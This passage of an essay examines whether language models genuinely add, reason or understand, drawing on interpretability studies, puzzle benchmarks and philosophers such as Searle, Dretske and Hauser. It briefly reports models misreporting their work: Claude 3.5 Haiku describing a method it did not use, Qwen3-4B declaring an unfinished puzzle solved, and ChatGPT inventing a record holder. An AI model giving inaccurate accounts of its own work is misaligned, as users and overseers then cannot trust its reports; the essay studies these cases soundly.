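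He concludes that any procedure of feasible size must take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results. We would call that addition, however odd the procedure was. Similarly, everybody accepts that a method published in 1962 is multiplication, though it looks nothing like the one children learn at school. It needs roughly n^1.585 steps for two n-digit numbers, compared with n² for the school method. For thousand-digit numbers, that is about 57,000 steps instead of a million.

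Levesque's argument works for a system that is right about practically any list. But many systems are right only some of the time, or only about small numbers, and a collection of shortcuts could be enough for that. A long run of correct answers can rule out a lookup table without showing that the machine has a general method. Researchers can examine the machine's internal workings to find out whether it uses shortcuts or a general method.

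Levesque also argues that conversation in Chinese is harder to fake than addition, so Searle could not give fluent answers from his instruction book without knowing Chinese. This step is less secure. We can recognise addition in Book B because we know what adding consists of, but we have no comparable account of what a person does when they understand a conversation.

### How networks add

Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7 because the count returns to 0 after 112. The training data contained about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first the network memorised these pairs and did badly on the rest, but after much more training it began to get the rest right too.

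Researchers call this change *grokking*. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) say in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that somebody discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. They add that a network usually becomes simpler when it groks, as though it had replaced a long list of answers with something more compact.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learnt. It represents each number as an angle, like a position on a clock face. To add *a* and *b*, it uses a rule from school trigonometry:

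cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Here *w* is 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*. The rule gives the network the angle for the sum without carrying. The network then scores each possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is correct. Combining several values of *k* helps separate the right answer from near misses. Children don't add this way, but the method works for every pair.

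The network had this method, and therefore the competence, before its scores improved. Millière and Rathkopf explain that the answers it had memorised earlier interfered with the method until further training removed them.

That network only did addition, but Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) studied several general-purpose language models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They found that the models do arithmetic with what they called a *bag of heuristics*, rather than a table of answers or a single general method. For example, one neuron might become active when the result lies between 150 and 180, and another when one of the numbers is even. Each neuron raises the probability of the answers that fit its pattern. Together they usually make the right answer the most probable, though none could produce it alone.

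In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum at about 92. Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ended in 5. Together these results gave 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

Combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit is a better method than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. If the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, only one number within that range has the right last digit, so the two pieces together determine an answer that neither gives alone.

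The researchers also found that the component for numbers ending in 6 and 9 became active in other settings, such as predicting the year in a journal citation, where a stored answer to "36 + 59" would not have been useful. When they asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. That account of its method was wrong, but the error does not show that the model was not adding.

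Other studies from 2025 looked at how models represent numbers. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three models represent numbers along a helix, or spiral, and argued that they add by rotation, much as Nanda's network does. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva found that models represent a number digit by digit rather than as a single quantity. The two findings overlap, since a circle with ten positions is one way to represent a digit. The models in all these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may add differently.

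The evidence is mixed by Levesque's standard. An estimate and a last digit are enough to add 36 and 59, but adding twenty ten-digit numbers this way would require an extraordinarily precise estimate. A model that answers immediately also has to write the leading digit before it has dealt with any carries from the right. It can avoid this problem by writing out the intermediate steps, and Ana similarly needs paper to multiply.

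### How people add

Studies of people also find a mixture of methods. Psychologists once averaged the times young children took to add small numbers, and concluded that the children counted up from the larger number. Robert Siegler (1987) looked at how children solved each problem and found that they did this only about a third of the time. On other problems they remembered the answer, counted from one, broke the numbers into easier parts, or guessed. Most children used several of these strategies.

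Adults rely more on memory. In Christian Lebiere's computer model of human arithmetic, which Davies (1999) summarises, a learner has to compute an answer many times before being able to retrieve it. Butterworth and colleagues describe a study in which the product of the two numbers best predicted how long people took to check a sum. The researchers who ran it suggested that people search a region of a mental table, which for 5 + 3 would contain 5 × 3 = 15 cells. Nobody took this to mean that adults cannot add, whether or not the suggestion was right.

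People also take shortcuts that resemble the ones inside language models. In *Why 2 + 2 = 5 looks so wrong*, Lester Krueger and Elizabeth Hallford (1984) found that people use a rule about odd and even numbers to reject wrong sums. The way we write numbers also affects how we add. In *Decade effects in mental addition*, Neth and Payne studied adults adding lists of numbers in their heads and classified the additions by how they relate to round sums, such as 7 + 3.

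These similarities are limited. The children Siegler studied chose one strategy for each problem, while a network runs several processes at once and combines their results. Krueger and Hallford's participants relied on whether numbers were odd or even to check answers they were shown, not to produce answers. Most adults have also learnt a written method they can use when shortcuts are not good enough. Still, nearly everyone uses a memorised table or a mixture of shortcuts to add, so using them does not show that someone cannot add.

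### Which processes count

Millière and Rathkopf use the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for the tendency to treat any substantial difference between a model's method and the human one as evidence that the model's method is not general, even if the model performs at least as well as people. They accept human abilities as a starting point for research. But a definition of an ability that included how human brains carry it out would rule out every machine before anyone examined one.

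Millière and Rathkopf propose that the process should be general and flexible, rather than humanlike. They say that a model with a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not handle new ones. That is a good reason to reject an incomplete table, but it does not explain what is wrong with Block's machine or Book A, which have an answer for every case within their limits. Levesque's explanation covers these as well. The answer to one sum in a table does not help with any other, so someone must supply every answer separately.

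This suggests a standard that does not favour humans. A process counts as genuine if it uses the relations that make answers correct, so that it can produce answers nobody has supplied. Hans fails because he responded to the questioner and not to the numbers. Book A fails because whoever compiled it did all the adding. Book B and Nanda's network pass. Claude 3.5 Haiku's method passes for sums like 36 + 59, as do most people's methods, but a method may pass for small numbers and fail for large ones. By this standard, a critic can still deny that a particular model can add numbers of a particular size, but not on the grounds that it only predicts words.

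Beckmann and Queloz apply a similar idea to understanding, which they take to be a matter of grasping how things are connected. They distinguish three levels:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects the different ways in which one thing can appear.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
- *Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with a rule that covers them, as happens in grokking.

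The example for the first level is a *feature*, or pattern of internal activity, that researchers at Anthropic found in an earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active when the model received mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", or pictures of the bridge. It reached its highest levels only for that bridge. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it *was* the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore influenced what the model wrote, rather than only being active when the topic came up.

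This is good evidence against the claim that a language model only keeps track of which words tend to occur together. It is evidence of understanding only if one accepts that understanding consists in making such connections. Searle would not accept that, and Beckmann and Queloz say only that the model has something that works *like* conceptual understanding. They emphasise that a model may use memorised text for one question, a shallow shortcut for another and a general rule for a third. They therefore recommend asking which mechanism handles a given task rather than whether language models as a class understand.

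Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, discuss attempts to find beliefs in language models using a *probe*, a small program trained to read a property from a model's internal activity. One probe seemed to detect whether the model took a statement to be true, but its makers had trained it on affirmative statements, and it failed when other researchers tried it on statements containing "not". Even a probe that handles "not" might be detecting what experts widely believe rather than what the model takes to be true, since the two usually coincide. Friedman and Duede argue that telling these possibilities apart requires examining not only the model's internal activity but also its behavior in many situations, including ones where it goes wrong.

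## Denials based on the machine's mistakes

Pfungst exposed Hans by finding conditions in which the horse got the sums wrong. Many critics of language models argue the same way. They accept that a model did well on one test, show that it does badly on another that should be no harder, and conclude that it never had the ability the first test seemed to reveal. Unlike Searle, these critics make claims that later tests can refute.

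### The robustness argument

Grzankowski and colleagues call this reasoning the *robustness strategy*. For a model M and a capability C, it runs as follows:

1. If M has C, then M should do well on every type of task for which having C is enough.
2. M fails at a task of that type.
3. Therefore we should be less confident that M has C, because C is no longer the best explanation of M's successes.

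How much a failure should lower our confidence that C is present depends on whether something other than a lack of C explains the failure equally well. The first step also needs care, because one capability is rarely enough for a task. Ana has to read a written sum before she can add it, so she may answer wrongly because of bad eyesight.

Language models were notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model receives the word as a few tokens and has no direct access to its letters. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore compare the failure to a problem with perception, and such a problem is weak evidence about the model's ability to think.

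A critic who suspects memorisation also has to choose a second test that differs enough from the first. If a model has passed the Sally–Anne test, renaming the two characters will not show much, since the training text may contain the same story with many different names. A new story about a mistaken belief would be better, but Grzankowski and colleagues point out that it is unclear how new it has to be.

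### Too many mistakes, wild mistakes and misplaced mistakes

Nobody concludes from one wrong sum that Ana cannot add, so the critic must explain why a model's mistakes are worse than hers. Cappelen and Dever consider three explanations.

The model may make *too many* mistakes. Cappelen and Dever take an eight-year-old as the minimum standard, since eight-year-olds plainly have beliefs and make plans. Blocks World problems involve rearranging a few blocks into a given order, one block at a time. An early model solved about 1 per cent of them, probably fewer than a child would. But such evidence dates quickly. Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues, who had tested the earlier models, reported in 2024 that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 per cent of their standard problems. They had also given such problems to 50 people, of whom 78 per cent produced a valid plan, and nobody would conclude that the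 other 11 could not plan.

A critic can still reply that o1-preview's score fell to 52.8 per cent when Valmeekam and colleagues disguised the same problems by replacing words such as "stack" with unrelated ones. People might find the disguised problems harder too, but the drop is a reason to doubt that the model had a fully general method.

A denial may instead be based on mistakes that are *too wild*. Someone who says "St Louis" when asked for the capital of Missouri has made an ordinary error (it is Jefferson City), but someone who says "grilled cheese sandwiches" does not seem to have understood the question. Cappelen and Dever reply that people also give wild answers when they are distracted or ill, and that a wild answer is weaker evidence against understanding once we can explain it.

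In a familiar puzzle, a farmer must ferry a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. Cappelen and Dever changed the puzzle so that everything fitted in the boat, but ChatGPT still described the usual series of crossings. When they told it to read the puzzle carefully and not to assume that it was a familiar one, it answered that the farmer should put everything in the boat and cross once. They compare ChatGPT to a student who reads too fast. This is a good excuse for the mistake, because the instruction corrected it without giving away the answer.

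Cappelen and Dever make a weaker excuse for ChatGPT's answer to a question about the record for crossing the English Channel on foot. ChatGPT invented a man who had done it at low tide. They suggest that it may have a compulsion to do whatever someone asks, and so gave a nonsensical answer rather than none. That might be true, but they would need to show that ChatGPT invents fewer answers when the user allows it to reject the question.

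Finally, a machine may make mistakes that we wouldn't expect from someone who had the ability. If someone adds 3,477 and 2,508 and gets 5,975, which is ten too few, we still think they can add. If they say that 1 and 1 make 3, we start to wonder whether they can. The "reversal curse" looks like an error of this second kind. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son.

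Anyone who can reason should be able to infer the second fact from the first, and Berglund and colleagues also found that models do this easily when the first fact is in the prompt. The models' trouble is therefore with retrieving the fact, not with reasoning from it. Cappelen and Dever think people may have similar trouble, because people store what they know about the Cruise family under the name of the family member who interests them.

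Cappelen and Dever also argue that conditions that are normal for people may not be normal for a model. When people see the hollow side of a mask as a face that bulges outwards, we blame the unusual object rather than their eyesight. The argument is reasonable, but a defender could misuse it by calling conditions abnormal whenever a model fails. To avoid this, the defender should say in advance which conditions are abnormal for a model and why.

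If a model's failures follow a pattern, it may be best to credit it with a narrower ability. Cappelen and Dever imagine a safecracker who can open mechanical and digital locks but not ones that read fingerprints. A gang could still plan jobs that involve only the locks he can open. If he failed at random, "he can open some locks" would be true but of little use to them.

### Causes of failure outside the ability

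A model may fail a task because of an auxiliary factor, something other than a lack of competence, just as a student may fail an exam for lack of a pen. Millière and Rathkopf use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the mistake of assuming that failure always shows a lack of competence. They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor in language models.

The first is an extra demand in the task. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether models were sensitive to English grammar. They asked a model which was the better sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability. Comparing probabilities often produced better results. Answering the question also required the model to make an explicit judgement about grammar, which many fluent speakers find difficult.

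A model may also make a mistake because it has too little computation available. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat a stage of its internal processing before it answers. They had it fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who tried to make lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big. After a few repetitions the model rated "jars" as more likely, but after more it rated "glow sticks" as more likely, which is right. Similarly, a person may be able to multiply large numbers on paper but not in their head.

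Millière and Rathkopf call the third kind *mechanistic interference*. Their example is the small network that had learnt a general method for addition while its memorised answers still interfered with that method.

It is not always obvious which causes of failure are auxiliary. Millière and Rathkopf propose that a cause is auxiliary if it lies outside the parts of the system that produce its successes. A failure that comes from those parts counts against the competence. This test works well when researchers know how a system succeeds, but they do not yet know this for most abilities of large models.

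Critics can also misjudge the human side of the comparison. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word *anthropofabulation* for scoring nonhumans against an inflated picture of human performance. In some of the ape research he cites, experimenters tested children on a familiar adult's lap but chimpanzees with a stranger behind a plastic screen, then attributed the difference in results to the chimpanzees' minds.

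Buckner finds the same bias in a claim that neural networks are incapable of "real" learning. The critics who made it held that real learners can justify what they have learnt using formal definitions, as a mathematics student might in a proof. By that standard, children do not really learn to walk or talk. When a critic has inflated human ability, the comparison needs to be made again with an accurate human score, and the machine may still do badly.

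### Nested sentences

Language is a natural place to look for a gap between people and machines. Chomsky thought that people can produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences because they unconsciously follow rules for building one structure inside another (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*).

Yair Lakretz and colleagues (2022) tested whether four transformers could handle such structures. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", "keys" requires the verb "are", and inside that pair "man" requires "holds". A system that relied only on the nearest noun would put "hold" after "cabinets". The researchers checked which verb form each model gave a higher probability. When the inner noun and verb were close together, the models were nearly perfect and did better than people. When three words such as "near the cabinets" separated them, the models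 fell below chance. People also found the longer sentences hard, but did better than the models.

Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models were given each sentence without any preparation. He gave larger models a prompt containing a few examples, still much less preparation than the people had received. The models then did as well as the people or better, including on sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tested on people. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have done no better than chance on the difficult sentences at first.

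A handful of examples could hardly teach a model English grammar, and anyone who objects that they taught the models the task would have to make the same objection about the people who had practised. Lakretz and colleagues' result is still evidence that these models did not apply the rule without help, but it is poor evidence that people have a grammatical ability that the models lack.

### Letter strings

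If "abc" changes to "abe", then "mno" should change to "mnq", because the last letter moves two places along the alphabet. Taylor Webb and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 puzzles like this and other tests of analogy, and found that it often matched or beat the average person.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) suspected that the model relied on having seen the ordinary alphabet many times. They gave people and models new puzzles that used the alphabet in a different order. If the alphabet began h, q, d, m, w, b, k, t, and "hqd" changed to "hqw", then "mwb" should change to "mwt". People coped well with the new alphabets, but the models' scores dropped. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models did not have a general ability to reason by analogy.

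Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting places along an unfamiliar list, which language models do badly. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, it could solve the puzzles. Millière and Rathkopf find this explanation plausible. People have to count too, but they can look back at the printed alphabet and run a finger along it.

The code was fair help if it only counted places and left the model to find the rule, just as a person who multiplies on paper still does the multiplication. Lewis and Mitchell could still say that anyone who reasons well should be able to count two places along a list. A better experiment might print a number under each letter. If the model then succeeded without code, the obstacle was counting, and if it still failed, Webb and colleagues would need another explanation.

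Part of this dispute is about what "analogical reasoning" includes. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the *specificity problem*. Some theories of belief, for example, include the discomfort people usually feel when they meet evidence against their beliefs. On such a theory, a machine that feels no discomfort has no beliefs, while on a very loose theory a chess computer has some. Similarly, if analogical reasoning includes applying a rule to any list, GPT-4 without code did not have it. If it means finding the rule, the evidence is much less clear. Researchers could settle the definition before the test, as they should settle the conditions and the pass mark.

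### The Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) reports tests that researchers at Apple ran on "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They used puzzles because they could make a puzzle longer without changing its rules.

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom. The aim is to move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move ten discs, you first move the top nine out of the way, then move the largest, then move the nine back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. One disc needs 1 move, two need 3, three need 7, and *n* discs need

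2*ⁿ* − 1 moves.

Shojaee and colleagues gave each model 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs, which need 31 moves. With eight or more, the solutions it tried in its reasoning were almost never correct. As the puzzles got larger, the accuracy of every reasoning model they tested eventually fell to near zero on every puzzle. The models also wrote less reasoning as they approached that point, although most were well below their limit on output length. When the prompt included a method for solving the puzzle, the models failed at about the same size.

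Small error rates compound over long puzzles. If a solver gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the other moves, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong, the chance of a perfect solution is *p* raised to the number of moves. The table shows the results.

| Discs | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right per move | 99.99% right per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
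| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% | 66% |

A person or machine that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time will complete ten discs without a mistake only about 36 per cent of the time. A solver whose success rate fell from 97 per cent with five discs to 2 per cent with twelve might seem to have lost the ability to solve the puzzle, but would be making mistakes at the same rate per move.

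This arithmetic only partly explains the models' failures, however. If "nearly perfect" with five discs means 95 per cent, the error rate is about 0.17 per cent per move, and the model should have solved eight discs about 66 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did far worse.

Shojaee and colleagues also found that Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs, but went wrong before the fiftieth move with twelve. The shortest solution for twelve discs begins with the entire 1,023-move solution for ten, because the top ten discs have to reach the third peg first. The model therefore failed at moves it could make when the puzzle was smaller. Neither a constant rate of random slips nor a method applied the same way every time would explain this.

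Part of the explanation may be that errors are not independent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Akshit Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and all the facts needed for a long task, so they only had to carry out the steps. The models made more errors per step as the task went on, partly because seeing their earlier errors made new ones more likely. Models that reasoned before answering were less affected by their earlier errors, and GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single answer.

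Critics of Shojaee and colleagues argued that writing out every move was the wrong test. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that several models were asked for a short computer program that would print the solution for 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves, and nearly always wrote a correct one. The tests were preliminary, and Alex Lawsen, who wrote the comment with a chatbot's help, later described it as a joke. A more serious problem is that textbooks and websites contain many programs for this puzzle, so the models may have been copying one. A puzzle that started with the discs scattered over all three pegs would be a better test, because the usual program would not solve it.

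Even so, the programs help explain why giving the models a method made no difference. If the models already knew the method, telling them again would add nothing. They had trouble carrying it out, which Shojaee and colleagues also regard as a limitation.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives some support to each side. It let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, and they still had difficulty at around eight discs, so the length of the answer was not the only problem. It also examined another of the puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river under certain restrictions. Shojaee and colleagues had used a boat that holds three people, which makes the puzzle impossible for six or more pairs. On solvable versions, models succeeded with over 100 pairs. Impossible puzzles don't explain Claude's failure with three pairs, however, because that version can be solved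 in 11 moves.

*BeyondBench* (2025) describes how Qwen3-4B, a small model, tried to solve the Tower of Hanoi with seven discs, which takes at least 127 moves. The model broke the rules at move 23, continued without correcting the error, and reported the puzzle solved after 63 moves, which would be enough for only six discs. This is worse than an occasional slip, because anybody keeping track of the discs would have seen that the puzzle was unfinished.

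Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They told a small language model the method, asked it for one move at a time, and had it answer repeatedly until one answer led by enough votes. The model could not have done this alone. But it could evidently fail over long sequences and still be very good at each step, and people also check one another's work when they need to avoid errors.

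### Mistakes people make

Psychologists have found many simple questions that people get wrong despite having the relevant knowledge. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", although they know the Ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues note that early or smaller language models often gave the same answer.

They see a similar cause in models' responses to an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash and his son needs an operation, but the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer when told that the mother had died in the crash, or that the surgeon was a man. People are probably less likely to make this mistake. But in both cases, a familiar question seems to trigger the usual answer before the details are checked.

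People are also sensitive to wording that makes no difference to the logic. Richard Griggs and James Cox (1982) asked students which of four cards they would have to turn over to check a rule. Nearly three-quarters chose correctly when the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, but none did when a rule with the same logical form was about letters and numbers. If a language model's scores changed that much, critics would take it as a sign that the model was not reasoning.

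Gary Lupyan (2013), in *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms*, tested educated adults on even simpler tasks. Some classified 798 as odd, presumably because two of its digits are odd. People also often denied that triangles with three unequal sides were triangles. They made these mistakes even without time pressure and when they could correctly state what makes a number odd or a shape a triangle. Lupyan argued that human minds only approximate the rules they follow and are always influenced to some degree by particular examples.

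These people can tell odd numbers from even ones. They would get nearly all numbers right, and would probably correct themselves if asked to look at the last digit. So occasionally failing to apply a rule one can state does not show that one lacks the concept. But these studies do not show that every similar mistake by a machine can be excused in the same way, since the machine may make it much more often or be unable to correct it.

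### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue that machines' mistakes differ from human ones in a way that undermines the use of human examinations to test them. The title refers to Potemkin villages, which were supposedly built as façades to impress visitors. In their leading example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then produced words that did not fit the scheme and, when asked, recognised that they did not rhyme.

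We can test whether people understand something with only a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the second line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will make the same mistake in every haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues define an *interpretation* of a concept as a function *f* that sorts every relevant piece of text into valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f*\*. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions, S, such that for every interpretation *f* that a person might have,

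if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in S, then *f* = *f*\*.

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must therefore understand the concept. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers them correctly but misinterprets the concept elsewhere.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that human tests are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts as people do. Their definition supports a weaker condition, that the test can detect whatever misunderstandings models have. For example, a model might treat the second line of a haiku as having nine syllables. Perhaps no person makes this mistake, but asking the model to define a haiku would still reveal it.

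The researchers then looked for misunderstandings that a test might not reveal. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and the models got 94.2 per cent right. The models then had to recognise, write and edit examples of the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed at 40 per cent of the writing tasks and the same share of the editing tasks. They were wrong about 27.5 per cent of the time when recognising examples, which is reported as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing.

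These are high rates for someone who can define the concept, but Mancoridis and colleagues do not compare them with scores from people who took the same tests. They judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. Lupyan's participants could define an odd number and still misclassify 798, which is a reason to doubt that judgment. Since a correct definition of an odd number does not guarantee that a person will apply the concept correctly, it is not a keystone for that concept.

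Human scores also matter because the official answers may be disputable. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine existing AI tests, mostly about social situations, morality and humour. On average, people agreed with the official answers only 69.7 per cent of the time. One official answer classed the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average. Some of the bias examples in Mancoridis and colleagues' test came from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Experts labelled these examples, but other sensible people might have disagreed with the labels.

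Auxiliary factors may also account for some failures. Rhymes depend on sound, so being trained on text without audio could explain a model's mistakes in rhyming, though not its mistakes in game theory.

In another test, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce either an example of a concept or something that was not an example, then asked them in a separate conversation which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. In a further test, models made up questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. o3-mini disagreed with the expected grade about 33 per cent of the time. Because it did so well on one test and so badly on the other, the two tests probably don't measure the same thing. Mancoridis and colleagues call the second result a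 lower bound on potemkin understanding, but it would also include careless grading errors.

Their work does give examiners a reason for caution, because a good definition from these models was weaker evidence that they could use the concept than we usually assume it is from a person. The remedy is to ask for examples as well as definitions, and to test people on the same questions.

### Which mistakes count against an ability

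Suppose the chatbot explains the tides well but wrongly says that an Earth with two moons would always have four high tides a day. The tides raised by the two moons would combine, and the result would depend on the moons' sizes and positions.

An examiner could first ask the question again in other words. If the chatbot answers correctly, and gets most similar questions right, it probably made a slip of the kind Ana might make. The examiner could then look for an obstacle, for example by letting the chatbot write out its working or use a list of the moons' positions. As with a masked ability, the help must not contain the answer. If the mistake disappears, it was weak evidence that the chatbot did not understand the tides, though it may be good evidence that it needs help to use what it understands.

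A more serious mistake would be for the chatbot to add two high tides for every moon, whatever the moons' positions, even after working through an example in which this was wrong. The examiner could then better explain its earlier success by saying that it had learnt "one moon, two tides" without grasping why. That explanation predicts further mistakes, as Pfungst's explanation of Hans did. If they occur, the chatbot does not understand how the moons' effects combine, although it may still understand other things about the tides.

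The examiner should draw the same conclusion about a pupil who made those mistakes. If pupils who the examiner thinks understand the tides also make them, the examiner may have set too high a standard or been too generous to the pupils. The comparison doesn't show which, but it does mean the examiner can't use the mistakes to deny understanding to the chatbot alone.

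## Denials based on missing meaning

In *Machines and the Mental* (1985), the American philosopher Fred Dretske argued that computers do not play games, prove theorems, or even add and subtract, because the symbols they handle mean nothing to them. His argument does not depend on machines making mistakes, so it applies even to a pocket calculator, which almost never gets a sum wrong.

### Whether a calculator adds

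Dretske distinguished what an instrument does from what a person does with it. When Ana measures a shelf with a ruler, nobody thinks the ruler has measured anything. On Dretske's view, when she adds with a calculator, she does the adding and the calculator only changes its display. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), he wrote that computers merely manipulate electrical impulses to which people have assigned numerical meanings.

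A simple circuit shows why Dretske's claim is plausible. Suppose a circuit has two inputs and one output, and the output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. Nothing inside the circuit determines whether it computes "and" or "or", because that depends on which voltage engineers let stand for "true". If a high voltage stands for "true", the circuit computes "and", since its output is true only when both inputs are. If a *low* voltage stands for "true", the same circuit computes "or", since its output is true whenever at least one input is.

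People have less freedom in how they interpret a machine's symbols once the machine is connected to something outside it. The counter on a football ground's turnstile goes up by one each time somebody passes, whatever anyone decides to call its total. Dretske agreed that such connections matter. He required some of a machine's symbols to be signs of the conditions they stand for, but he did not think this was enough to make the machine a thinker.

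Dretske's example was a police dog that smells marijuana in a suitcase and wags its tail, as its trainers have taught it to. Something in the dog's brain reliably indicates marijuana, so in one sense it *means* that marijuana is there. Dretske still denied that the dog thinks there is marijuana in the suitcase. The brain state moves the tail, but "it isn't this content that wags the tail". He held that when he himself smelled marijuana and wagged his finger, the meaning of his brain state helped produce the movement.

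The philosopher Beckermann, in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* (1989), objected that by this standard not even people respond to meaning. A notice that says "Fire!" in a language Ana has never learnt will not make her run, although it has the right meaning. People act on the meaning they have learnt to connect with a sign, and dogs can learn such connections too. Beckermann imagined a dog called Hasso whose owner rings a bell whenever there is food in the kitchen. If the owner starts ringing it only when it rains, the bell then means rain, but Hasso still runs to the kitchen.

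In a later book, *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske developed an account that covers Hasso's case. Hasso learnt to run when he heard the bell because it used to go with food, so the bell's old meaning helps to explain what he does today. But on this account, dogs respond to meaning, and perhaps so does anything else that learns what a sign indicates. The account still excludes pocket calculators, because they don't learn.

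### Hauser's calculator and Rapaport's reply

Hauser (1993), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing*, reached the opposite conclusion about his own calculator, which he named Cal:

1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. Therefore Cal thinks.

Hauser thought both premises were obvious and the intuition that calculators do not think was mistaken. He defended the argument by asking whether each objection would also count against people. One objection is that Cal's figures mean something only to us. Hauser replied that if this only means that calculating feels like something for Ana and like nothing for Cal, it is an objection about consciousness. He preferred Dretske's version of the objection, because other people can check causal connections between signs and things.

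Even so, Hauser gave two reasons to doubt that meaning depends on such connections as heavily as Dretske supposed. People born blind can use the word "red" correctly, and Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, wrote books full of words for things she could not see or hear. It would be absurd to say that most of those words meant nothing to her. Numbers are also a bad case for Dretske, since nobody can see or touch the number two. Even if meaning two by "2" requires being able to apply it to pairs of things, someone cut off from all outside sensation could still count breaths, and Hauser thought that Cal could similarly count key presses.

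In *Because mere calculating isn't thinking* (1993), Rapaport agreed that Cal calculates but disputed that calculating is thinking. He pointed out that a pocket calculator cannot count its key presses, but it can connect the numerals on its buttons with internal states that serve as numbers, and the "+" button with an operation on those states. Rapaport thought these connections provided enough meaning for arithmetic. But Cal cannot set its own problems or interpret its own results, and it does not know what adding is.

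Rapaport therefore distinguished a minimal sense of "thinking", having at least one mental ability, from a maximal sense, having most or all of them. Cal thinks only in the minimal sense, which Rapaport found unsurprising. He also wondered where minimal thinking stops. A machine that can add only 2 and 3 might think a little, but a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on the front and "5" on the back surely doesn't think at all. Rapaport was tempted to draw the line between things that carry out a process and things that merely have the answer written on them.

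In his rejoinder, published with the other two papers in Hauser and Rapaport (2005), *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, Hauser argued that a difference in amount does not give a word two senses. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a glass does, but both contain water in the same sense. He added that cats cannot pass for human in conversation either, so the maximal sense would imply that cats do not think.

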